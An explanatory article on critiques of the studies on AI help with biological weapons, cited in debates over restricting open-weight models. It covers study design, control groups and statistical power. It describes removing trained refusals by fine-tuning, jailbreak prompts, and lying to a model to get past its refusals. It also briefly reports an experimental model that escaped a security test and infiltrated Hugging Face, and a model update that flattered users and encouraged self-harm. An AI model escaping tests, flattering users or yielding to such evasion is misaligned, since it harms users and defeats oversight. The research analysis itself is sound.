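# Academic critiques of the misuse studies behind proposals to restrict open-weight AI models

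## Open-weight models, misuse and what a study would have to show

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Since 2023 researchers have published studies reporting that such models, or chatbots like them, could help people make biological weapons or break into computers, and advocates of limits on releasing weights have cited those studies. Other academics, mostly in machine learning and technology policy, object that many of the studies had no comparison group, tested only a handful of people, or measured something very different from a real attack. Defenders of the studies have replied, and the dispute is partly about statistics and partly about how much proof a government needs before it acts on a danger that nobody can undo.

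### What changes when the weights are public

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. As Sharma (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the weights encode what the model learned in training. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the weights can run it without spending that money again.

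Most users type into an app while the model runs on the company's computers, so they never have the file containing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, ranks models by how much access outsiders have. At the lowest level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next three levels, people can use it through an app, programmers can call it from their own software, and customers can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a small data set of their own. Open-weight models begin at the level above these, where the weights are available for download. People often call them "open source", but the term is loose because most developers don't release the training data and code.

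A company that serves a model from its own machines can see what users ask, check who they are and close their accounts. When someone runs downloaded weights on a private computer, the developer cannot see what they do with the model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note a partial exception for people who run open models on commercial hosting platforms, since those platforms know what they are serving and could do some monitoring on the developer's behalf.

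The developer also cannot recall a model once its weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served through ChatGPT, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote. If someone finds a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it.

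Safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, are also weaker in open-weight models. A filter is a separate program, so a user who controls the computer can leave it off. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning removes them, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned for that purpose are in circulation. Users also get past refusals in closed models with carefully worded prompts, and some companies sell fine-tuning access that can weaken those refusals. The difference between open and closed models is therefore a matter of degree for safeguards, though it is close to absolute for recall.

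The same loss of control brings benefits, which any restriction would put at risk. Hospitals and banks can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and outside researchers can study a model's inner workings. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and infiltrated Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

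### From a dangerous answer to a restriction

Researchers can easily show that a model with its safeguards removed will answer dangerous questions. Concluding that its weights should not be public requires five more claims: that the answers are accurate, that they are better than what the same person could find elsewhere, that lack of knowledge was what had been stopping the attacker, that attackers will use the model, and that withholding the weights will keep them from getting the capability.

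Accuracy is the easiest to test because experts can grade answers, though a novice may not be able to tell correct answers from confident mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues focus most on the comparison with other sources. They point out that an open model may give correct information about pandemic pathogens, which may also be on the public internet. They are concerned with marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what the internet, closed models and already released models allow. They propose a six-step framework for assessing it.

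Whether lack of knowledge was the obstacle is a question about biology more than about AI. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that finding information is an early step, after which an attacker must still produce a hazardous agent and spread it. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, failed to weaponize anthrax although its biologist had access to relevant written protocols. But the paper also distinguishes between kinds of tacit knowledge. A chatbot can do little to teach the muscle memory of handling a pipette, though it might help a good deal with small undocumented adjustments that an experienced colleague could explain if asked, and with problems that draw on several specialties.

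*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge, offers a further reply. It argues that equipment and materials may be the bottleneck today, but that laboratory automation and outsourcing are easing it and some kinds of knowledge help people get around it. This is a reasonable argument for measuring knowledge, but it doesn't establish how much any given amount of knowledge raises the chance of an attack.

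Evidence that attackers use open models varies greatly by type of harm. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so no experiment is needed to show that offenders use them. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful malicious use of open models to automate searches for software flaws, though that is a long time ago in this field. Biological attacks are so rare that a lack of known cases is weak evidence either way.

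The remaining claim is that a restriction would work. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, doubts that limits on American developers would stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber ability. An imperfect restriction can still be useful, because delay gives defenders time and removing a model from the big hosting sites deters casual users, even if determined ones find a copy.

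### Six out of ten

Most of these studies try to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance at a task that is due to having AI help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that some organizations reserve the word for help to malicious actors, and it objects that "uplift" presumes an improvement when AI help might make no difference or even hurt. The important part of the definition, though, is that the AI help must have caused the improvement.

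In a hypothetical study, ten volunteers without scientific training attempt a difficult planning task with a model's help, and six succeed. That 60% success rate doesn't show how much the model helped unless it is compared with the success rate of similar people who had only a search engine. If one in ten of them succeeded, the model would seem to have made a large difference, but if six in ten did, it would seem to have made none.

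The baseline is the performance of a control group, whose members do the same task without the model, usually with internet access. Researchers should assign people to the two groups at random, because volunteers who choose to work with AI may be more capable or more motivated to begin with. Testing the same people before and after they get the model is a poor substitute, since they may improve through practice alone. Red-team exercises, in which people play attackers to find out what a system would help them do, usually lack a randomly assigned control group. Benchmarks, which score a model on fixed questions or tasks, don't involve human participants.

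Control groups that don't use AI are getting harder to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that control participants can consult a commercial chatbot at home after hours. If they do, the measured difference between the groups shrinks, and the study may miss a real effect.

The choice of control also determines what the study measures. If six of ten participants succeed with the new model, five of ten with an older open model already in circulation, and one of ten with a search engine, the new model adds five successes over the search engine but only one over the older model. The comparison with the older model is more relevant to a decision about releasing the new one.

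Chance also affects the result. Six successes against one is a gap of 50 percentage points, but another twenty volunteers would give a different number. A confidence interval, usually set at 95%, is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. With groups this small, the choice of method can determine whether a result counts as statistically significant. One common method gives an interval of roughly 8 to 75 points, which excludes zero but includes anything from a slight advantage to a very large one. Under Fisher's exact test, a stricter calculation, chance would still produce a split this lopsided about 6% of the time if the model had no effect, which just misses the conventional 5% cut-off for significance.

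The reassuring result is just as uncertain. With six successes in each group, the study would have found no difference, but the interval would run from about 37 points worse to 37 points better, so the study could not have ruled out a large difference.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the model doubles the success rate, from 30% to 60%. By the exact test, a study with ten people per group would detect that increase about one time in eight. Reaching 80% power, a usual target, takes between 40 and 50 people per group. Studies need far more people when success is rare, and rare successes are what worry people about biological weapons. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 people per group. Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With ten people per group, a gap must be at least five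 people to be significant, so a study that detected the true 30-point gain would report it as 50 points or more.

Ten participants per group is small but realistic. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory study with eight participants. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants.

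### Who disagrees with whom

The people who run the biological studies come largely from biosecurity. Their early work included classroom exercises at MIT, and some later teams moved into real laboratories. Many of them know the statistical objections. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) states that its pilot was too small for significant results, and argues that future studies should concentrate on how a model helps people rather than on significance. Secrecy complicates their position. For security or commercial reasons, the researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, so outsiders can't check those three.

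The critics are mostly machine-learning and policy academics, and their central text is the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Its co-authors include staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which have a stake in open release, but that does not affect whether its argument about baselines is sound. The paper says that the evidence available in early 2024 was too thin to characterize the added risk for most kinds of misuse, but it does not call open models safe.

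Another group accepts much of this criticism but still favors caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats marginal risk as a sensible measure but warns that small increases add up. In the invented example, if each new model helps one more volunteer in ten succeed, no single release looks serious, but after five releases, five more volunteers in ten succeed than before. These groups overlap more than the public debate suggests. Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and Henderson co-wrote both the 2024 critique and the paper with Casper and colleagues, which warns that open models could soon cross critical capability thresholds.

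### The restrictions on offer

The bluntest proposal is a ban. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a draft that would give the federal government power to stop a release. The draft also includes a duty of care for AI companies, a form of liability under which a developer may publish a model but is liable for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Liability is hard to apply to open weights because it is unclear who should be responsible when a stranger has modified the model.

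Licensing would require permission before publication, which in the United States raises the question of whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled but would build free-speech protections into any licensing regime anyway.

Export controls require a license to send a technology to foreigners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed such a requirement on two of Anthropic's models. The company couldn't verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic could do this because the models were closed. A developer can't switch off a model once its weights are public, so a control has to apply before then or elsewhere in the supply chain.

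The mildest option is to test models before release and let the results determine whether the weights are published. OpenAI has asked Congress to make such testing mandatory, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The voluntary federal review that existed in August 2026 apparently excluded open-weight models, which MacCarthy (2026) criticizes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Testing also depends more than the other options on the disputed research, because someone has to decide what result is bad enough to stop a release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that nobody has yet set such thresholds for open-weight models, and argues that these models need a different margin of safety because so few protections remain once the weights are released.

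## Exercises with no comparison group

Much of the early evidence that chatbots could help people obtain biological weapons came from two small exercises at MIT in 2023. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues ran the first in a classroom and the second as a hackathon. Neither exercise had a control group, so neither could measure uplift. Policy papers still cited the classroom exercise, and a pseudonymous blogger traced the citations back and objected.

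### One hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a session of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. "Dual-use" technology is technology that people can use for harm as well as good. Students and instructors with no graduate training in the sciences and no technical background in biology formed three groups of three or four. They had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. Each group had an hour to learn from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, using one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. The paper is based on what the groups reported at the end.

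The chatbots named four viruses that specialists count among the most threatening. They outlined how scientists obtain such viruses, linked to published protocols and suggested that someone without laboratory skills could hire a contractor. They also missed a requirement that makes one of the four much harder to produce. Two groups used prompts found online to get past occasional refusals. The third group phrased its questions as worries about laboratory accidents and met no refusals.

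Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified some, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, mainly because no publicly known virus was likely to cause one. In their methods section, they described the work as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records and said they published because the results worried them.

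The exercise needed a comparison group of students with only a search engine. The students could search on their own phones and laptops during the hour, so nobody can tell which findings came from the chatbots. The paper also does not define success. A comparison group would have fixed the design, but the sample would still have been too small. Even if all three chatbot groups had succeeded and all three search groups had failed, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in ten by Fisher's exact test.

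The exercise showed that in mid-2023 ordinary chatbots would discuss these matters with laypeople. This finding concerns safeguards and applies to closed models such as GPT-4, so it gives no particular reason to restrict open weights. Soice and colleagues didn't propose restricting them either. They proposed that outside experts evaluate new models larger than GPT-3 before the public gets access, that DNA suppliers screen all orders, and that developers leave the most dangerous publications out of training data. By their preliminary estimate, this last measure would remove less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

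### Seventeen participants and two versions of Llama

The hackathon dealt with open weights directly. For *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people around Boston, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The virus killed tens of millions of people, but most people today have some immunity to it. After talking to specialists, the team estimated a roughly 95% chance that it would not spread, which made it a fairly safe test case.

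Participants worked with two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest language model with public weights. The "Base" version kept Meta's safeguards. For the "Spicy" version, the team took a model that another developer had fine-tuned to answer anything and trained it further on published virology papers. Participants asked both versions their questions, used either answer to write the next question, and searched the web for papers named in the answers.

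Participants also had to play an implausibly honest bioterrorist who stated the purpose of every question. Llama-2's safeguards were patchy, and the researchers wanted to imitate a future model whose safeguards worked, so they chose requests blatant enough that even the Base model would refuse them. The Spicy model then represented the same future model with its safeguards removed. The team planned to extrapolate from what Llama-2 could do to account for the greater ability of future models.

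Eleven of the 17 participants closely followed the instructions. Base almost always refused their requests, and Spicy almost always tried to help. The team had written a private checklist of the key information on several routes to the virus, and scored the chat logs against it. After one to three hours, no participant had enough information to complete any route, though one came very close. Spicy made up facts and references, which wasted a lot of participants' time, but all except one still found it much more helpful than Base.

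The researchers then questioned Spicy themselves and found that it could supply any checklist item participants had missed, if asked the right question. In their own trial, the model guided a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognize and ignore its wrong answers. That condition undermines most of the result, because a novice lacks the knowledge that lets people who wrote the checklist spot wrong answers. These tests show what information the model contained, which is quite different from what a novice could get out of it.

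A score of zero out of 17 also doesn't show that the model was harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from zero to about 20%, or to about 28% counting only the 11 participants who followed the instructions. Nobody knows what the same people would have managed with a search engine. Gopal and colleagues withheld the checklist and most of the chat logs for safety reasons, so readers can't check the scoring. People with a legitimate interest may ask for more of the logs.

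From this, the team drew the broad conclusion that publishing the weights of advanced models would spread the knowledge needed to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards. They proposed that a developer who published weights, or failed to prevent their leak or theft, be liable for any catastrophe above a set number of deaths or amount of damage, no matter who caused it. They based this on nuclear power, where plant owners are liable for accidents regardless of fault. That makes the proposal stricter than the duty of care in the recent Senate draft.

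Developers would also have to carry insurance, with premiums that rose with the model's biological ability. Gopal and colleagues liked this because insurers would then pay for good evaluations. But to set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how much a model adds to the chance of a catastrophe, and their own experiment doesn't help with that estimate. Critics also replied that compulsory catastrophe insurance would amount to a ban, since few people who give software away could afford it.

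### Substitutes and blockers

In November 2023, a blogger who writes as 1a3orn posted *Propaganda or Science*, a long attack on this literature. The post begins by saying that anyone who wants to restrict open models on biological grounds should show two things. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that models provide, or will provide, information that people can't easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that the lack of this information is a significant part of what stops people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn draws an analogy to the atomic bomb, whose builders need refined uranium far more than they need a physics textbook, so governments control the uranium.

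Substitution and blockers are two of the five claims that have to hold before a dangerous answer justifies a restriction. Substitution is close to what Kapoor and colleagues called marginal risk in the framework they published a few months later, which they also used to score the hackathon paper. Both MIT exercises fail on substitution because they had no search-only group, and they provide little evidence about blockers because nobody did any laboratory work.

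Gopal and colleagues anticipated the first objection, writing that they weren't claiming the information was otherwise unattainable. They argued that a model works as a tutor, helping people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. 1a3orn responded with a parody that replaced language models with "Google search" in the same paragraph, turning it into an argument for outlawing search engines. One reader objected that small inconveniences stop people, so a model could raise the risk even if everything it said was already online.

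The best defense of the hackathon's premise is that a model can make information faster and more convenient to get. That is a fair point, but testing it requires a control group. A study should measure how long people take and how often they give up, both with a model and without one. The hackathon timed only people who had the model.

### Following the footnotes

1a3orn then followed up every citation about biological risk in the policy paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). In it, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argue that some models of the near future may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They want developers to assess the risks before releasing weights and to consider sharing models in more limited ways. They list liability, licensing and fines as options for governments.

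Some of the citations led to background papers, for example on chemistry software into which human experts had built much of the necessary knowledge. Others led to AI companies. Seger and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the claim that the model could re-engineer known harmful compounds, but 1a3orn found that the report was about compounds whose details were already online. Anthropic's evidence was better. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and the company judged that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, though probably not by much at the time. Internet access alone is the right comparison, but Anthropic published its judgment without the data behind it, so outsiders could not tell how the company had reached it.

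The two remaining papers were the classroom exercise and *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* reports no experiment, leaves open whether chatbots teach these subjects better than search engines do, and calls for careful tests. It also cites the classroom exercise, as does a statement from a biosecurity meeting that Seger and colleagues cite on a neighboring point. Apart from the companies' statements about their own models, the only experiment supporting the policy paper's claim about chatbots and biological weapons was this one-hour exercise with three groups of students.

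A later citation of the exercise also overstates its results. 1a3orn quotes a paper from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which cites the exercise as support for the statement that systems like ChatGPT can give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. Soice and colleagues report that the chatbots linked to protocols scientists had already published, and that the students had no time to ask for a walk-through of any of them.

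1a3orn's essay also overstated its case by introducing the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models. Readers quickly pointed out that the paper doesn't recommend a ban. In a footnote, Seger and colleagues say that they don't claim existing models are too risky and make no prediction about the next generation. But elsewhere they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could pose extreme risks. 1a3orn replied that the footnote, taken literally, makes the recommendation a truism, since everyone agrees that developers shouldn't release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits.

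The two passages can be reconciled, because planning for a danger isn't the same as predicting it. But a planning assumption still needs some support, and on biology the support was thin. The rest of the argument is less vulnerable to this criticism, because it also draws on cyberattacks, disinformation and the fact that nobody can recall published weights. 1a3orn did not check those citations but guessed that they are no better. In a comment under the essay, one of the policy paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of the biological literature and of how strongly the paper had stated its case.

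The essay's harshest passage is about Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, which had paid for the hackathon and supported many of the organizations in the chain of citations. 1a3orn suggested that it had either failed to notice that the studies it funded were badly designed or got the citations it wanted. Commenters who knew the funder doubted the second explanation. One said that grantees choose their own projects, and another noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute of a researcher whom 1a3orn cites against fears of biological misuse. The funding explains little in any case, because an experiment without a control group can't measure uplift, whoever pays for it.

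### What the second version changed

When the hackathon paper first appeared in October 2023, critics immediately objected to its lack of a search-engine baseline and to the extra training on virology papers. They argued that if a model trained on public papers repeated their contents, the danger lay in the papers, and the model was no more to blame than a search index would be.

On November 1 the team posted a second version. By 1a3orn's account, it stated that the virology training had made no real difference, so the Spicy model behaved much like one that had merely lost its safeguards. This answered the second complaint, but 1a3orn was suspicious because the paper described no experiment comparing a model with the virology training to one without it.

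A co-author who posts on the forum LessWrong as a_g replied there that the team had compared the fine-tuned model with Base, using a trick prompt to get past Base's refusals. The two models revealed about the same amount of the route to the virus. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the fine-tuning to help and had included it because a determined attacker might try it.

The new sentence therefore had a basis, and 1a3orn's suspicion that it had none looks wrong. The complaint about reporting still stands, because a result that changes how readers understand the main experiment belongs in the paper, with its method and numbers, rather than in a forum comment.

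The comparison also complicates the paper's argument, because if a trick prompt got as much out of Base as fine-tuning got out of Spicy, an attacker in 2023 didn't need to modify the weights to reach the information. The students in the classroom had also used trick prompts to get past the refusals of closed models. Gopal and colleagues could correctly answer that companies at least keep control of closed models, but their experiment didn't test that.

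The team spent about $20 on the virology training, and Llama-2's training data probably already included much of the literature. A null result under those conditions is weak evidence about a model that starts with no knowledge of virology, or about an attacker with a bigger budget. It therefore doesn't support 1a3orn's further, half-joking conclusion that if virology training adds nothing, developers can safely publish a model that never learned virology, because nobody will be able to teach it the subject afterwards.

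### The claim about future models

The same co-author, a_g, conceded the main point, that a search-engine control would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it, for reasons a_g didn't give in the comment, and was now considering whether to add one. Without it, the paper could not support the view that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. But a_g held that the central claim was about future models, which would know more and make fewer mistakes, and that this claim still stood.

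The experiment shows that people can remove safeguards once weights are public, which was hardly in doubt. Gopal and colleagues built the Spicy model from one that someone else had already posted online, and they note that users had posted an uncensored version of a smaller Llama-2 within two days of its release. Their experiment adds a figure for the cost of removing the refusals, about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the model.

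Even the difference between the two versions is partly a result of the instructions. Participants were told to announce themselves as terrorists, so they were bound to find Base useless, because it refused such requests. A real attacker would lie. One participant did so at Spicy's suggestion, posing as a virologist who wanted to develop vaccines, and Base stopped refusing. The gap between Base and Spicy therefore overstates what open weights gave an attacker in 2023. It would be accurate for a later time only if closed models by then had safeguards that lying couldn't defeat, as the team assumed from the start.

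The hackathon provides no evidence for the forecast that models would improve, because the team tested only one model and a trend needs at least two points. The forecast rested on the general record of progress in AI, and it turned out to be right. Whether better models enable more people to make a weapon is a separate question. To answer it with experiments like this one, researchers would have to test a weaker and a stronger model, each against a search-only group, and see whether the gap was wider with the stronger model.

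The conclusion that weights are dangerous however well developers safeguard them also goes too far, because the experiment tested only one kind of safeguard, trained refusals. Esvelt's classroom paper had recommended another, keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Removing the refusals from a model trained that way would not give it knowledge it had never learned, though further training might teach it some of the excluded material.

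a_g had a better argument, which doesn't depend on the hackathon at all. Anyone who is sure that language models won't help with biological weapons should be willing to bet that they will have almost no effect on drug development or general biology over the next three to ten years. Few people would take that bet, and the same knowledge serves both ends. The co-author also caught 1a3orn in an inconsistency. The essay weighs cancer cures that future models might deliver against attacks on the scale of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, when the fear is of a pandemic. If the benefits come from future models, so should the risks.

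If a tool makes professional biologists faster, that is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. Professional biologists already have laboratories, training and colleagues, and the tool may do much less for someone who has none of these. A controlled experiment could have tested this.

The co-author a_g conceded that the team could perhaps have made the same claims without running the hackathon, but said it would then have been less clear to a policy audience that models can assist non-experts. On this account the hackathon was a demonstration. That is a legitimate purpose, but an official who reads that 17 people took part, and that one came very close, may well mistake it for a measurement.

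Secrecy makes this harder to sort out. A commenter who worked at SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit to which several of the hackathon's authors belonged, said that people in the field are often convinced partly by evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. The commenter also hoped to see the hackathon repeated with a group that had no model. 1a3orn replied that researchers who want laws passed based on secret evidence must be beyond reproach in the reasoning they do show, and should pay trusted opponents to work with them. Including a search-only group, however, would not have required revealing any secrets.

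### Who took up the critique

1a3orn's essay was pseudonymous and came from outside academia. It was not published in a journal, but both MIT papers were also preprints. Readers can check its arguments against the papers it cites, and a co-author of the hackathon paper agreed with it on the central point.

The essay reached the press within two weeks. In *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Matsakis (2023) reported that a number of AI researchers had shared it on social media. Her article came out shortly after Vice President Kamala Harris warned of AI-made bioweapons in a speech. Matsakis concluded that there wasn't yet enough evidence that language models raised the risk, especially compared with a search engine. She also found that AI researchers who wrote about the danger rarely mentioned the difficulty of the laboratory work, which biosecurity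 scholars had described to her. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, said that each stage requires different, highly trained specialists.

Rocco Casagrande, who ran Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had tested Claude for Anthropic, was not reassured. He told Matsakis that the models were far more capable in science than he had expected. He based this on his firm's tests, but Anthropic had not released the data from them.

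*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) still cites the hackathon paper. By the end of 2023, though, people on both sides of the argument were already waiting for work by RAND, an American research institute, that was meant to find out whether a model gave attackers any real advantage. Matsakis and a_g each pointed to this work.

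## Planning exercises with an internet-only comparison group

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment with the control group that the MIT exercises lacked. Both teams gave some participants a chatbot and the internet, gave others the internet alone, and had experts score what both groups wrote. Neither team reported a statistically significant difference. The two data sets support different conclusions, and neither provides much evidence about a model with its safeguards removed, although many readers took the results as reassurance.

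### Twelve teams at RAND

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers and plan a biological attack. Ideally, each team had a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. There were four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person.

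Four biology experts scored the plans' biological feasibility and four security experts scored their operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, which gives uneven plans a lower score than a simple average would. A plan with a 5 and a 1 gets about 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3.

The chatbot teams scored slightly lower on average (3.30) than the internet-only teams (3.52). The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if chatbots made no difference, was 0.64. Teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points below them. No plan scored close to 7, the lowest score RAND classed as satisfactory.

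Three extra teams, all with chatbots, worked on one of the scenarios. Two of them had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they got the lowest and third-lowest of the 15 scores. The third team was skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals and got the highest score, 5.24, but it seems to have succeeded mostly by reading scientific papers carefully. Its score was also somewhat inflated, because only four experts graded the plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

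Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's members mattered more than its access to a chatbot. This is a problem for their comparison, since one unusual team among the four internet-only teams can shift the baseline. One of those teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and it scored lowest.

### GPT-4 and a hundred volunteers

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with more people and narrower tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. They had five hours and typically needed about three.

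Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had tested Claude for Anthropic, wrote the tasks and the scoring keys. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how difficult they found each task.

With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points. OpenAI warned that the completeness gains might partly reflect wordiness, because chatbots write long answers while people searching the web don't record everything they find. Participants with GPT-4 were no faster or more inventive than the control group, and they found the tasks about as hard. None of the gains was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and OpenAI described the result as "at most a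 mild uplift" in accuracy.

### The footnote about the correction

A researcher who runs 20 tests on something that has no effect should expect about one of them to be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. OpenAI compared the groups on every measure, for every task, and separately for experts and students. With as many as 50 tests, the threshold would fall from 5% to 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

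Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, based his critique on this footnote. He argued that the correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons and report whichever one works, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. In his view, the needless correction had hidden a result that should worry people.

He is right that a single planned test needs no correction, but someone has to choose that test before seeing the data, and OpenAI listed five measures without saying which was the main one. Picking total accuracy afterwards because it came out well raises the risk of a false positive, which the correction is designed to limit. However, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when measures overlap, as accuracy and completeness surely do. The result is suggestive, and the replication Marcus asked for, with one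 measure chosen in advance, would have settled the matter.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and he compared this to five coins all landing tails, which happens one time in 32. But the five results are not independent, because the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain the better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task.

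Marcus also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. This is a fourfold increase, but a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 35% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Marcus himself called the cut-off of 8 arbitrary.

OpenAI itself made the best argument against its headline finding when it noted that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) agree in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They warn that the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks, and want researchers to publish both the corrected and the raw p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. If OpenAI had reported these figures for total accuracy in its main text, readers could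 have applied whatever threshold they preferred.

### "Not significant" and "no effect"

Mouton and colleagues state that planning a biological attack was beyond the ability of the chatbots available in summer 2023. Near the end of the report, they also write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk." The second statement is much easier to defend, because their published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.25 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better.

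The team said it could have detected a change of about one point. That claim is generous, because a true effect of that size would have reached significance only about half the time. The team estimated that confirming a gap as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger.

Walsh (2024), reviewing both experiments in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought each team had overstated its conclusion. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, though its study had only looked at plans. OpenAI wrote about creating biological threats, when it had tested people's ability to find information. He added that the same differences might have been statistically significant with many more participants. That would have strengthened the evidence for the gains OpenAI found, but in RAND's study the same gap in a larger sample would have shown that chatbots made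 the plans worse.

Walsh also criticized OpenAI's scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, and so could score about the same as someone who had found nothing. The rule makes some sense, since an attacker who fails at an early step can't carry out the later ones, but it hides partial help. Each of the five tasks dealt with a different agent and process, so Walsh was mistaken in objecting that OpenAI used only one threat scenario. OpenAI divided the tasks this way so that nobody would learn how to make a complete weapon, but as a result no participant planned an attack from beginning to end.

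The press was less careful than the researchers. The news item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* said that GPT-4 posed negligible additional risk, under a headline calling it no more risky than online search. Some of the academics who had demanded control groups also read too much into the results. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, co-written by Kapoor and Bommasani, among others, mentions the small samples but still concludes that public chatbots do not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) repeats the mistake. It describes the results of a small trial by the developer Reflection as not statistically significant but still concludes that neither of the two models compared gives novices material help.

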